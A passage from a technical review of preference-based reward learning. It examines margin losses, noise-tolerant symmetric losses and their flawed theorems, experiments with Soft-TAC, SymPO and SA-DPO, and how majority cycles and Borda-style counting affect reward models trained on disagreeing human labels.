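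It is less clear how far the theorem applies to real reward models. *Mind the Gap* argues that language models satisfy the condition because they compute continuous functions, but the condition requires a common limit on how quickly all rewards in the class can change. If the class contains every positive multiple of its rewards, as the previous section assumed, any reward that separates a pair has multiples that separate it by more than ε, so the class cannot meet both of the theorem's conditions. The theorem also does not apply when text length is capped, because there are then finitely many pairs and therefore a smallest gap that the class can achieve. When the data are finite and some reward orders them correctly, *Mind the Gap* itself proves a positive result by scaling that reward up. The theorem therefore matters mainly for models with bounded scores or weights and data that contain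 many near-duplicates.

### Adding a margin

The paper's remedy is to require every reward in the class to score the two responses in every pair at least γ apart. The excess 0-1 risk is then at most the excess logistic risk divided by γ, apart from corrections for the limits of the class. A continuous network usually cannot meet this requirement. If it prefers response A for one prompt and response B for another, and the first prompt can be changed smoothly into the second, the score difference must be zero somewhere in between.

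The paper therefore moves the margin into the loss:

margin-shifted logistic loss = log(1 + exp(γ − m)).

A wrongly ordered or tied pair now has a loss of at least log(1 + exp(γ)), which is 0.69 for γ = 0 and 1.31 for γ = 1. Dividing the shifted risk by this number gives an upper bound on the 0-1 risk. With γ = 0, this is the opening inequality.

*Mind the Gap* describes a margin as necessary for a useful guarantee, but the negative theorem also applies to the shifted loss. That loss is still continuous and non-increasing, so the same one-pair proof works. The paper's new bound is consistent with the theorem because it includes an extra term for how far the class falls short of the required margin. For two responses that no reward can separate by more than 0.01, this term is close to 1, and the bound is again uninformative. The term vanishes if the class contains all multiples of a reward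 that orders every pair correctly. But then the ordinary logistic risk can also approach zero, so the inequality with log 2 already gives a guarantee.

A margin may still help training in practice. The paper's method, SA-DPO, is DPO with a margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. The researchers compared it with plain DPO and with SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B five times with each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. They then measured how often the models ordered test pairs correctly.

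| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less similar half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

Most of the benefit was on the hardest pairs. With a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another dataset, SA-DPO led DPO by about two percentage points on both halves. An automatic judge preferred the responses of the Qwen model trained with SA-DPO to those of the one trained with DPO 58.5% of the time.

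The reason for the improvement is less certain. In a test with 100 artificial pairs of near-synonymous responses, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003. *Mind the Gap* attributes this to SA-DPO relaxing the margin for synonyms. But plain DPO has no margin to relax, and for the same score gap the shifted loss is never lower than the ordinary one. SA-DPO also ended with a larger average gap between the synonyms than DPO, about 6.3 compared with 1.7, although it is meant to avoid forcing such responses apart.

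## What does zero clean risk achieve when labels are noisy?

If some reward has zero 0-1 risk on the correct labels, wrong labels do not change which rewards minimise the 0-1 risk, as long as fewer than half of the labels on each pair are wrong. This holds even if the share of wrong labels is unknown and varies from pair to pair. If no reward has zero risk on the correct labels, a reward that is worse on the correct labels can have the lowest risk on the noisy ones, even with unlimited data.

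### Clean labels and noise rates

Each pair x has a clean label y, which counts as correct. The observed label is y with probability 1 − η(x) and −y with probability η(x), where η is the noise rate. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites rates of 8% to 38.5% for real classification datasets.

Uniform noise has the same rate on every pair, as when a rater presses the wrong button in 10% of cases. The rate of input-dependent noise varies with the pair. Muslimani and colleagues point out that raters can easily tell very different trajectories apart but may struggle with similar ones. The rate of class-conditional noise depends on the clean label. For example, a rater who favours the right-hand clip makes more mistakes when the left-hand clip is better.

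Manwani and Sastry call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising its risk on noisy labels gives the same accuracy on clean labels as minimising its clean risk. The definition sets no minimum accuracy, so a noise-tolerant loss may still lead to a poor reward.

### Uniform noise

A loss L is symmetric if L(m) + L(−m) equals the same constant K for every margin m. The sum is 1 for the sigmoid and ramp losses and 2 for 1 − tanh(m). The logistic loss is not symmetric, because its sum is 1.39 at m = 0 and 5.01 at m = 5.

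The proof, which Ghosh and colleagues gave in 2014, starts with a single pair. Let m be the margin under the clean label. The observed label is wrong with probability η, and the margin is then −m, so the expected loss is

(1 − η) L(m) + η L(−m) = (1 − η) L(m) + η (K − L(m)) = ηK + (1 − 2η) L(m).

If η is the same everywhere, averaging over all pairs gives

noisy risk = ηK + (1 − 2η) × clean risk.

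When η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so the noisy risk ranks all rewards exactly as the clean risk does. This half of the theorem holds even if no reward has zero clean risk. For example, rewards with clean sigmoid risks of 0.10 and 0.20 have noisy risks of 0.34 and 0.38 at 30% noise.

Noise still increases the number of comparisons needed, because it brings the risks of different rewards closer together. At 40% noise, the difference in risk between two rewards is a fifth of what it would be without noise, so telling them apart with the same confidence takes roughly 25 times as many comparisons. The theorem concerns expected risk, so it does not account for this increase.

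Few convenient losses are symmetric. Manwani and Sastry show by counterexample that the hinge, logistic and exponential losses do not tolerate even uniform noise. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) note in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* that the only convex symmetric loss for two labels is the unhinged loss, 1 − m, up to scale and an additive constant. Symmetry means that L(m) = K − L(−m). If L is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so L is both convex and concave and its graph must be a straight line.

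The 0-1 loss is symmetric except on ties, which count as errors under either label. Under noise, a tied pair therefore has an expected loss of 1, higher than the 1 − η for a misordered pair. This can change the ranking of rewards that tie many pairs, an exception that Ghosh and colleagues overlook.

### Where the proof uses the zero

When the noise rate varies, the average becomes

noisy risk = K × E[η(x)] + E[(1 − 2η(x)) L(m)].

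The first term is the same for every reward. The second is the clean risk with each pair weighted by 1 − 2η(x), so a pair with perfect labels has weight 1 and a pair with 40% noise has weight 0.2. The reward that minimises this weighted risk may differ from the one with the lowest clean risk.

Suppose a reward has zero clean risk under a nonnegative loss. Its loss is then zero on almost every pair, so the weighted average is also zero, whatever the weights. No reward can do better, because the weights and losses are never negative, so this reward also minimises the noisy risk. The argument does not cover the unhinged loss, which can be negative.

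Any other reward that minimises the noisy risk must also have a weighted average loss of zero. Since the weights are positive, its loss is zero on almost every pair. For the 0-1 loss, the rewards with zero clean risk form the population aligned set, defined here on clean labels. So if the class contains an aligned reward and the noise rate is below one half on almost every pair, the minimisers of the noisy 0-1 risk are exactly the aligned rewards in the class.

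Ties do not affect this result. On a pair with noise rate η, the expected loss is η for the correct order, 1 − η for the wrong order and 1 for a tie. If η is below one half on every pair, the correct order has the lowest expected loss, and the lowest noisy risk is the average noise rate, not zero. On pairs where η is exactly one half, both orders have the same expected loss, and where η is above one half, the wrong order has the lower expected loss.

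The 2017 version by Ghosh and colleagues covers k labels. It requires a noise rate below (k − 1)/k and noise that is equally likely to produce each incorrect label. With two labels, the limit is one half, and the second condition always holds because there is only one incorrect label.

### What goes wrong without a zero-risk reward

Manwani and Sastry show that zero clean risk matters with an example of 16 equally likely points in a plane. The correct boundary between the two classes is curved, but training can choose only straight lines. The best line misclassifies points 9 and 10, a clean error rate of 12.5%. Another line misclassifies points 3, 5, 7 and 10, a clean error rate of 25%.

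Suppose the noise rate is 0.125 at point 9 and 0.4 at points 3, 5 and 7. Both lines get point 10 wrong, so it does not affect the comparison. The better line's other error, at point 9, has a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. The worse line's other three errors, at points 3, 5 and 7, each have a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 0.6 in total. The worse line therefore has the lower noisy risk, by 0.15/16, or about 0.009.

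The same can happen to a reward when preferences form a cycle. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and these pairs make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the comparisons. The order A, B, C gets only the last pair wrong, so it has the lowest possible clean 0-1 risk, 0.2.

Now suppose this person is biased towards the right-hand clip. When the left-hand clip is better, they choose the wrong one 40% of the time, but when the right-hand clip is better, they always choose it. The program always shows A to the left of B and C, and B to the left of C.

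| Order | Clean risk | Noisy risk on A–B | Noisy risk on B–C | Noisy risk on A–C | Total noisy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |

The order B, C, A has the lower noisy risk, although its clean risk is twice as high.

This example contradicts Proposition 1 of *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, which states that class-conditional noise with rates below one half never changes how a symmetric loss ranks rewards. The example also applies to the ramp loss, which equals the 0-1 loss when every return difference has an absolute value of at least 1.

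The proof swaps the two options in randomly chosen pairs after people have answered, and reverses the labels to match. This leaves every reward's risk unchanged. The proof then treats the noise as uniform at the average rate, which is 0.32 here. But the swap does not change which labels are wrong, so 40% of those on A–B are still wrong and none of those on A–C are. The proposition does hold if the program randomises the positions before people answer, because the noise rate is then 0.2 on every pair.

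#### A bound on the damage

If the lowest clean risk is ε instead of zero, Ghosh and colleagues show that the reward chosen under noise has a clean risk of at most

ε / (1 − 2η_max),

where η_max is the highest noise rate on any pair. The weights are at most 1, so the best reward's weighted risk is at most ε. The reward chosen under noise has a weighted risk no higher than that, and since every weight is at least 1 − 2η_max, dividing by this number gives the bound.

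The factor is 1.25 at 10% noise, 2.5 at 30% and 5 at 40%, and it grows without limit as the noise approaches 50%. In the cycle example, the actual clean risk is 0.4, but the bound is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is too loose to be useful.

The factor can be reduced to (1 − 2η_min) / (1 − 2η_max), where η_min is the lowest noise rate, because no weight exceeds 1 − 2η_min. The reduced factor equals 1 when the noise is uniform, so the harm to the expected-risk minimiser comes from differences in the noise rate between pairs, not from a high rate as such.

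Manwani and Sastry suggest treating the more likely label for each input as the clean one. The classifier that always predicts this label then has zero clean 0-1 risk by definition. For comparisons, zero risk would still require some reward in the class to agree with every majority, and it is debatable whether a minority's answers are errors.

### Losses that only approach zero

The sigmoid loss is positive at every margin m, so its clean risk is never exactly zero. Ghosh and colleagues (2014) acknowledge that the zero-risk condition may therefore be very restrictive. To address this, they use a steeper loss, 1 / (1 + exp(βm)), with a large β. Their Theorem 2 states that if the best classifier makes no errors on clean labels, the sigmoid loss tolerates input-dependent noise for every β at or above some finite β_M.

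The proof compares the best classifier with a competitor and divides the inputs into three groups:

- Where the competitor is wrong, the best classifier has the lower loss, and its advantage approaches a fixed positive amount as β grows.
- Where the competitor is right by a larger margin, the competitor has the lower loss, but its advantage shrinks to zero.
- Where the competitor is right by an equal or smaller margin, the best classifier does at least as well.

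A large enough β therefore makes the best classifier beat any given competitor. However, in the proof, β depends on the competitor, whereas the theorem requires a single β that works for all competitors.

This gap makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose a robot can either do a job worth x, where x is uniform between −1 and 1, or stay put. Training only has to learn θ, the reward for staying put. People prefer the job when x is positive, so θ = 0 orders almost every pair correctly. By symmetry, θ = 0 also minimises the clean sigmoid risk at every β.

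Suppose that 40% of the labels are wrong when x is negative and none are wrong when x is positive. Lowering θ slightly below zero misorders some pairs that have weight 0.2 but increases the margins on pairs that have weight 1. For large β, the noisy risk is lowest at θ ≈ log(0.2)/β = −1.61/β.

| β | θ that minimises the noisy risk | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.36 | 50% |
| 10 | −0.161 | 8.0% |
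| 100 | −0.0161 | 0.80% |
| 1,000 | −0.00161 | 0.08% |

Any given negative θ does worse than θ = 0 once β is large enough, as in the proof, but some other θ closer to zero then does better than θ = 0. No finite β therefore gives the accuracy of clean labels. The theorem holds if there are finitely many classifiers to choose from, because the largest β needed for any one of them is enough for all.

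#### What remains true

Reaching zero exactly is not essential, because an infimum of zero gives a useful guarantee too. Suppose that the class contains an aligned reward and all its positive multiples. The infimum of the noisy sigmoid risk is then the average noise rate. If training gets within δ of it, the clean sigmoid risk is at most δ / (1 − 2η_max). Every misordered or tied pair has a sigmoid loss of at least 1/2, so the reward misorders or ties at most a share

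2δ / (1 − 2η_max)

of the pairs. With noise of up to 40% and δ = 0.001, that is 1%. In the robot example, allowing training to scale up all returns together would have the same effect as raising β.

The ramp loss can meet the original condition exactly, because with steepness β it is zero at margins of 1/β or more. If an aligned reward's margins are all at least some positive number, a large enough β gives zero clean risk, and the proof for input-dependent noise applies directly. In the robot example, no β is large enough because x can be arbitrarily close to zero.

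Zhou and colleagues relax the symmetry condition instead. They call a loss asymmetric if, whenever one label has more weight than any other, minimising the weighted loss leads to the same prediction as minimising the loss for that label alone. Symmetric losses are a special case. Their noise-tolerance theorem still assumes that some function in the class minimises the loss on every clean example. They justify this assumption by noting that large neural networks can approximate almost any function. This justification is weaker for rewards, because even a large network cannot fit a cycle of preferences if it gives each trajectory a single score.

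### Theorem 2 on Soft-TAC

Muslimani and colleagues apply the 2017 theorem to Soft-TAC, the loss 1 − tanh(αm). Their Theorem 2 states that, as α → ∞, Soft-TAC has the same minimiser under noisy labels as under clean ones if the noise rate is below one half on every pair. They prove this by checking two conditions, symmetry and zero clean risk.

Symmetry holds at every α, since (1 − tanh(αm)) + (1 + tanh(αm)) = 2.

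The proof of zero clean risk uses a reward from the population aligned set, but the stated assumption covers only the sample. In the cycle example, ten independent comparisons miss the A–C pair with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. When they do, the order A, B, C fits the whole sample, although no reward fits the population. In that population, the lean towards the right-hand clip makes a worse order win, so the theorem's conclusion can fail even when its stated assumption holds.

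The next step in the proof is to fix the aligned reward and let α grow. The loss then tends to zero on almost every pair. It never exceeds 2, so the expected risk also tends to zero by the dominated convergence theorem. This step is correct, but the proof's conclusion that the risk equals zero holds only for the limiting loss.

The limiting loss is symmetric even on ties, which have a loss of 1 under either label. So if the class contains an aligned reward for the population, the theorem holds for this loss, and its minimisers are exactly the aligned rewards, with or without noise. However, like the 0-1 loss, it gives gradient methods no direction to follow.

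At a finite α, Soft-TAC is twice a sigmoid loss with β = 2α, so the robot example applies. In that example, the minimiser under noise misorders half of the pairs when α = 1. Muslimani and colleagues use α = 1 in all their experiments, to match the usual form of the logistic loss. The size of the returns determines how far this setting is from the large-α limit.

### Experiments with Soft-TAC

Muslimani and colleagues trained rewards with Soft-TAC and with the logistic loss, then trained agents on them. The agent has to land a craft on a pad in Lunar Lander, move a robot arm to a target in Reacher, and make a one-legged robot hop forward in Hopper. The table gives returns under each environment's built-in reward.

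| Task and measure | Labels | Soft-TAC | Logistic loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 148 pairs from one person | 70% | 50% | 0.29 |
| Reacher, return | about 9,900 pairs from each of seven people | −23.3 | −30.6 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, return | about 5,700 pairs from each of six people | 1,011 | 991 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 1,429 pairs ranked by lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 0.003 |

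Only the difference in Gran Turismo is statistically significant. In Reacher, one person's data account for more than 60% of the total improvement. Agents trained on the built-in rewards did far better than either method, with a return of −3.5 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper.

The Reacher and Hopper labels come from numerical ratings, with pairs of equal ratings left out. Each person's preferences therefore contain no cycles, and some score for whole trajectories fits all of that person's preferences. It is less clear whether the networks could represent such a score as a sum of step rewards. In Lunar Lander, none of the 20 learned rewards agreed with all 148 comparisons. The best had a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.88, so it ordered 94% of the pairs correctly if it tied none.

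In Gran Turismo, the coefficients were about 0.97 for Soft-TAC and 0.965 for the logistic loss, which correspond to roughly 21 and 25 misordered pairs if there were no ties. So the largest gain came in a task where zero risk was apparently out of reach. Noise tolerance does not explain this gain either, because a program assigned the labels from recorded lap times, so there were no rater errors.

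The rewards learned with Soft-TAC and the logistic loss ordered almost the same share of pairs correctly, but produced lap times seven seconds apart. The size of the learned weight on progress along the track explains this gap better than accuracy does. The weight was 7.0 under Soft-TAC and 0.5 under the logistic loss, and a larger weight makes speed count for more relative to the rest of the reward. The default weight of 1 led to laps of 276.0 seconds, between the other two results.

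Muslimani and colleagues also give a small example with one wrong label. Five items have values from 0 to 4, and the reward is a single weight times the value. Four comparisons correctly favour the larger of two neighbouring values, and a fifth wrongly favours 2 over 4. Under Soft-TAC, the gradient from the wrong label fades and the weight reaches about 2.3 by the end of training. Under the logistic loss, the wrong label keeps pulling the weight down, and the minimum is at about 0.53. Both weights are positive, so both rewards rank all five items correctly, and the wrong label affects only the scale of the reward.

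For a timid driving style, experts ranked recordings of races, which gave 118 comparisons. The rewards learned with Soft-TAC had coefficients of about −0.27, so they contradicted most of these comparisons. Agents trained on these rewards nevertheless averaged 1.0 collisions per race, compared with 4.4 under the default reward. The learned rewards gave nothing for overtaking and penalised collisions more than the default did.

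### Experiments with added noise

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* tests the effect of label noise by reversing randomly chosen labels. The first experiment uses 10,000 training pairs of the handwritten digit images described earlier. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked the larger digit higher in test pairs.

| Labels reversed | Ramp | Sigmoid | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged |
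|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 91.2% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 85.6% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses were much more robust to label noise than the logistic and hinge losses. Lemire Paquin and colleagues attribute this to these losses reducing the influence of badly misclassified examples, which are more likely to have wrong labels. The unhinged loss instead gives more influence to examples the model already classifies correctly.

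Even the ramp loss did 21 percentage points worse at 40% noise, although uniform noise does not change how it ranks rewards by expected risk. This is probably because the sample was limited and the differences in risk are only a fifth as large at that noise level as without noise.

The paper leaves input-dependent noise to future work, but this experiment contains some. The labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with the digits as rewards, so the smaller digit wins 27% of the time when the digits differ by 1 and 12% when they differ by 2. If the larger digit counts as correct, about 8.6% of the labels are wrong before any are deliberately reversed. A reward that recognised every digit could have zero clean risk under both the 0-1 loss and the ramp loss, so the condition for tolerating input-dependent noise can be met in principle. The ramp loss was the most accurate at every noise level.

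The second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. SymPO, the paper's method, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one. Another AI model judged whether each new response was more helpful than a reference response.

| Method | HH, no labels reversed | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no labels reversed | UltraFeedback, 40% |
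|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO, which uses the true noise rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| SymPO, ramp loss | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

When researchers reversed 40% of the labels, the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO grew from 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points on HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of the final lead therefore existed before they reversed any labels. That initial lead may come from errors in the original data, or the sigmoid loss may suit this kind of training for other reasons. The added noise was uniform, so the theory did not require a zero-risk reward to handle it.

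## What if people disagree with one another?

If each label comes from a randomly chosen person, lasting disagreement on a non-negligible share of pairs makes the population aligned set empty, even if every individual is perfectly consistent. The usual solution, which Manwani and Sastry suggest for classifiers, is to define the more likely label as the clean one, so that the majority's answer counts as correct and any other answer counts as noise.

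The noise rate on a pair is the fraction of people in the minority, which is below one half unless the vote is tied. This rate might be 2% on one pair and 45% on another. When it varies like this, the exact guarantee for the 0-1 loss holds only if some reward has zero clean risk. Such a reward must agree with the majority on almost every pair, so whether one exists depends on the majority relation.

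### Majorities that no reward can match

Suppose a third of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet wrote about in 1785.

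If the three pairs are equally frequent, the lowest possible clean 0-1 risk is 1/3, as in one person's cycle. The noise rate is also 1/3 on every pair. The bound for training on noisy labels, ε / (1 − 2η_max), is therefore (1/3) / (1/3) = 1, which is uninformative because 0-1 risk can't exceed 1. The refined bound gives 1/3 because the noise is uniform here. But three orders have that risk (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B), and the labels give no reason to prefer one of them.

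The minimiser of the logistic loss gives all three responses the same score, because each wins 2/3 + 1/3 = 1 of its two comparisons on average. The minimiser's risk is log 2, or 0.693, compared with 0.637 if each pair could have its own score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, explain the difference with log-odds. A perfect fit requires a reward gap of log 2 from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. These gaps add up to 3 log 2, but the gaps of any reward add up to zero around a cycle.

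Dong and colleagues divide the excess logistic risk into an embedding loss, which comes from responses that have identical features in the model, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no score can fit. Suppose a model uses only one feature, which A and C share and B lacks. A and C are then identical in the model, so the cycle cannot be detected and the whole excess of 0.057 is embedding loss. If we add a feature that separates A from C, the whole excess becomes agreement cost.

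They conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. But richer features cannot raise the lowest possible expected risk if the function that turns features into scores is unrestricted, because that function can ignore the new features. In their experiments, loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, probably because of limited data, a limited scoring function or imperfect training.

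If the reward can give each response any score, it can agree with the majority's preferences whenever they contain no cycles, just as it can with one person's. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) confirm this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. But if the reward must be a weighted sum of features, it may be unable to match the majority's ranking, even when some reward of this form fits each individual's ranking, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) note in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

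For example, three tourists might each enjoy two of three activities: museums and beaches, museums and hikes, or beaches and hikes. Each values an hour of an activity they enjoy at 1 and an hour of the other activity at 0. Offered either two hours of museums or an hour each of beach and hiking, the first two choose the museums and the third chooses the mixture. Likewise, two of the three prefer two hours of beach to an hour each of museums and hiking, and two of the three prefer two hours of hiking to an hour each of museums and beach. To agree with all three majority preferences, a reward with a fixed value per hour would have to value each activity above the average of the other two, which is impossible. The majority's aligned set is therefore empty, even though each tourist's is non-empty and these three pairs contain no cycle.

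### How often do majorities cycle?

People can rank three responses in six ways. Liu, Long and colleagues drew the population shares of the six rankings at random, with every combination of shares equally likely, and found a cycle about 6% of the time. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the exact probability under this assumption as 1/16.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If three people rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible outcomes produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples with independent orders, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 43%. With 150 responses it is at least 94%. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of three or more people, the probability approaches one exponentially fast as responses are added. Their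 proof also covers the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and people tend to rank heavier responses higher, if the weights stay within fixed limits.

These cycles arise because the panel is small. Dong and colleagues cite the theorem as if it concerned a growing number of annotators, but adding annotators makes cycles less likely when the weights differ. Under the Luce model, a random person ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ is the weight of response i. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the majority of the whole population prefers the response with the larger weight, and its preferences never cycle. The theorem therefore shows that the majority votes of a few raters are unreliable when there are many responses, not that a large population has cyclic preferences.

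*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that cycles are much more likely when all the pairwise votes are nearly tied. These cycles do little harm, because a reward that goes against a 51% majority contradicts the preferences of only slightly more people than one that follows it.

The share of elections with cycles varies between real datasets. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. Another 8% had an option that lost to none but tied with at least one. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle, because every option loses to another, so following the losses eventually leads back to an earlier option. The same calculation gives 35% for rankings of cities. The collection also includes Formula 1 and the Tour de France, with sporting results treated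 as votes. According to *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020), there was too little research to say how common cycles are in real elections, though some large ones had contained them.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark for language models. The voters were measures such as accuracy and running time, and a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three measures. These figures don't measure how often human majorities cycle over a language model's responses.

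### What the logistic loss counts

Rankings fitted with the logistic loss can differ from majority preferences because they result from a different voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if all pairs are equally frequent and each response can have any score, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. They add a small penalty on large scores so that a minimiser always exists. This way of counting wins also reversed a majority in the earlier three-response example.

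Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colours by three to two. But red wins seven of its ten comparisons, blue six and green two, so the logistic minimiser ranks red first. It gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's and so predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do.

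Without green, blue would win. All five people rank green directly below red, so green acts as a slightly worse copy of red and mainly adds to red's wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity to near-copies among the known weaknesses of Borda counting. It also suggests that the rule's tendency to favour widely acceptable options may explain why some models seem like a "safe average".

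Borda counting also rewards dishonest answers, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose that the two people who favour red prefer blue to green. If they say so, blue has eight wins and red has seven. If they claim to prefer green to blue, they reduce blue's wins to six, and red comes first.

The result also depends on which responses people see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally large groups that disagree about two responses. Raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which DPO ranks the first two. More data do not help, because changing the share changes the expected risk.

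They also show that the method can favour mediocre responses. In their example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The average reward is higher for long and short summaries (1.33) than for medium ones (1), but DPO ranks the medium ones highest. Majority voting would do the same, however, since 50.3% of answers favour a medium summary over either alternative. Both rules count answers without accounting for how much each choice matters to people.

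### When the reward contradicts everyone

Ge and colleagues judge methods by two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires the reward to rank one response above another if everybody does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward to follow the majority's preferences if they form a ranking that some reward in the class can express. They prove that when rewards are weighted sums of features, training with the logistic loss or other common convex losses, such as the hinge, can violate both requirements.

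This example adapts their idea. Two thirds of people judge responses only by helpfulness, the rest judge only by harmlessness, and all six pairs of responses are equally frequent. The reward is a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Reward that minimises the logistic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 1 | −0.014 |
| M | 10 | −30 | 0.47 |
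| N | 100 | −50 | 0.87 |

Everyone prefers L to K, but K gets the higher reward. A reward equal to helpfulness would agree with every majority, so the class contains a reward with zero clean risk. Minimising the logistic loss doesn't find it because of M and N. People prefer these to K and L by only two to one, so the loss favours moderate scores, about 0.5 for M and 0.9 for N. Their harmlessness scores, −30 and −50, are almost in this proportion, but their helpfulness scores, 10 and 100, are far from it. The best fit therefore depends almost entirely on harmlessness, with a negative weight. L and K are so similar that their comparison has little influence on the fit.

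This cannot happen if each response can have any score and all pairs are equally frequent. If everyone prefers L to K, anyone who prefers K to a third response also prefers L to it, so L wins more comparisons than K. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. The paper's polynomial examples need more responses as the degree rises, from four for degree 1 to 32 for degree 5. It also shows that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums of features respect unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in every direction, although majority consistency can still fail.

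A simpler remedy is to replace all the answers on a pair with the majority's answer before training. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees majority consistency. But if no reward in the class agrees with every majority, the method can go against a unanimous preference, because a unanimous vote and a narrow one produce the same label. Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, never does this. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as the class allows. The rule assumes that each person's ranking fits some reward in the class.

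Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured such violations on rankings from 2,710 groups of five people, with each group ranking four AI-written statements. Where the majority preferences in a group formed a cycle, they dropped enough of them to break it. In samples of 500 groups, a linear reward trained with the logistic loss reversed 2.2% of unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises such reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. So a linear reward can have a clean risk of little more than 1% on these pairs. But they measured this on the statements used for fitting, with 768 features for 2,000 statements, so the result is weak evidence about new statements.

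### Error or legitimate difference?

Calling the minority's answers noise is reasonable when a question has a correct answer. Raters who prefer a response naming the wrong president are mistaken, and their labels should not affect the aligned set. The majority is then a good guide as long as most people are right about each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which following the majority works. Suppose people's valuations of each response vary around an average, and these variations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Under mild conditions on that distribution, the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. The majority relation then has no cycles, and the logistic minimiser ranks responses by their average value.

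Ge and colleagues object that people may also disagree because they have different values or priorities, in which case there is no shared correct answer against which to call a label wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users find the information a small nuisance, worth −1, and the other 20% gain 10 from it. Including it has an average value of +1.2, but the majority label favours leaving it out. A reward in the aligned set for majority labels therefore scores the response without it higher. A noise-tolerant loss makes training produce such a reward more reliably, and so disregard the students who need the information.

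A better loss can't recover the average from these labels either. If the minority gained only 2, the average would be −0.4, but everyone would still give the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average value from anonymous comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

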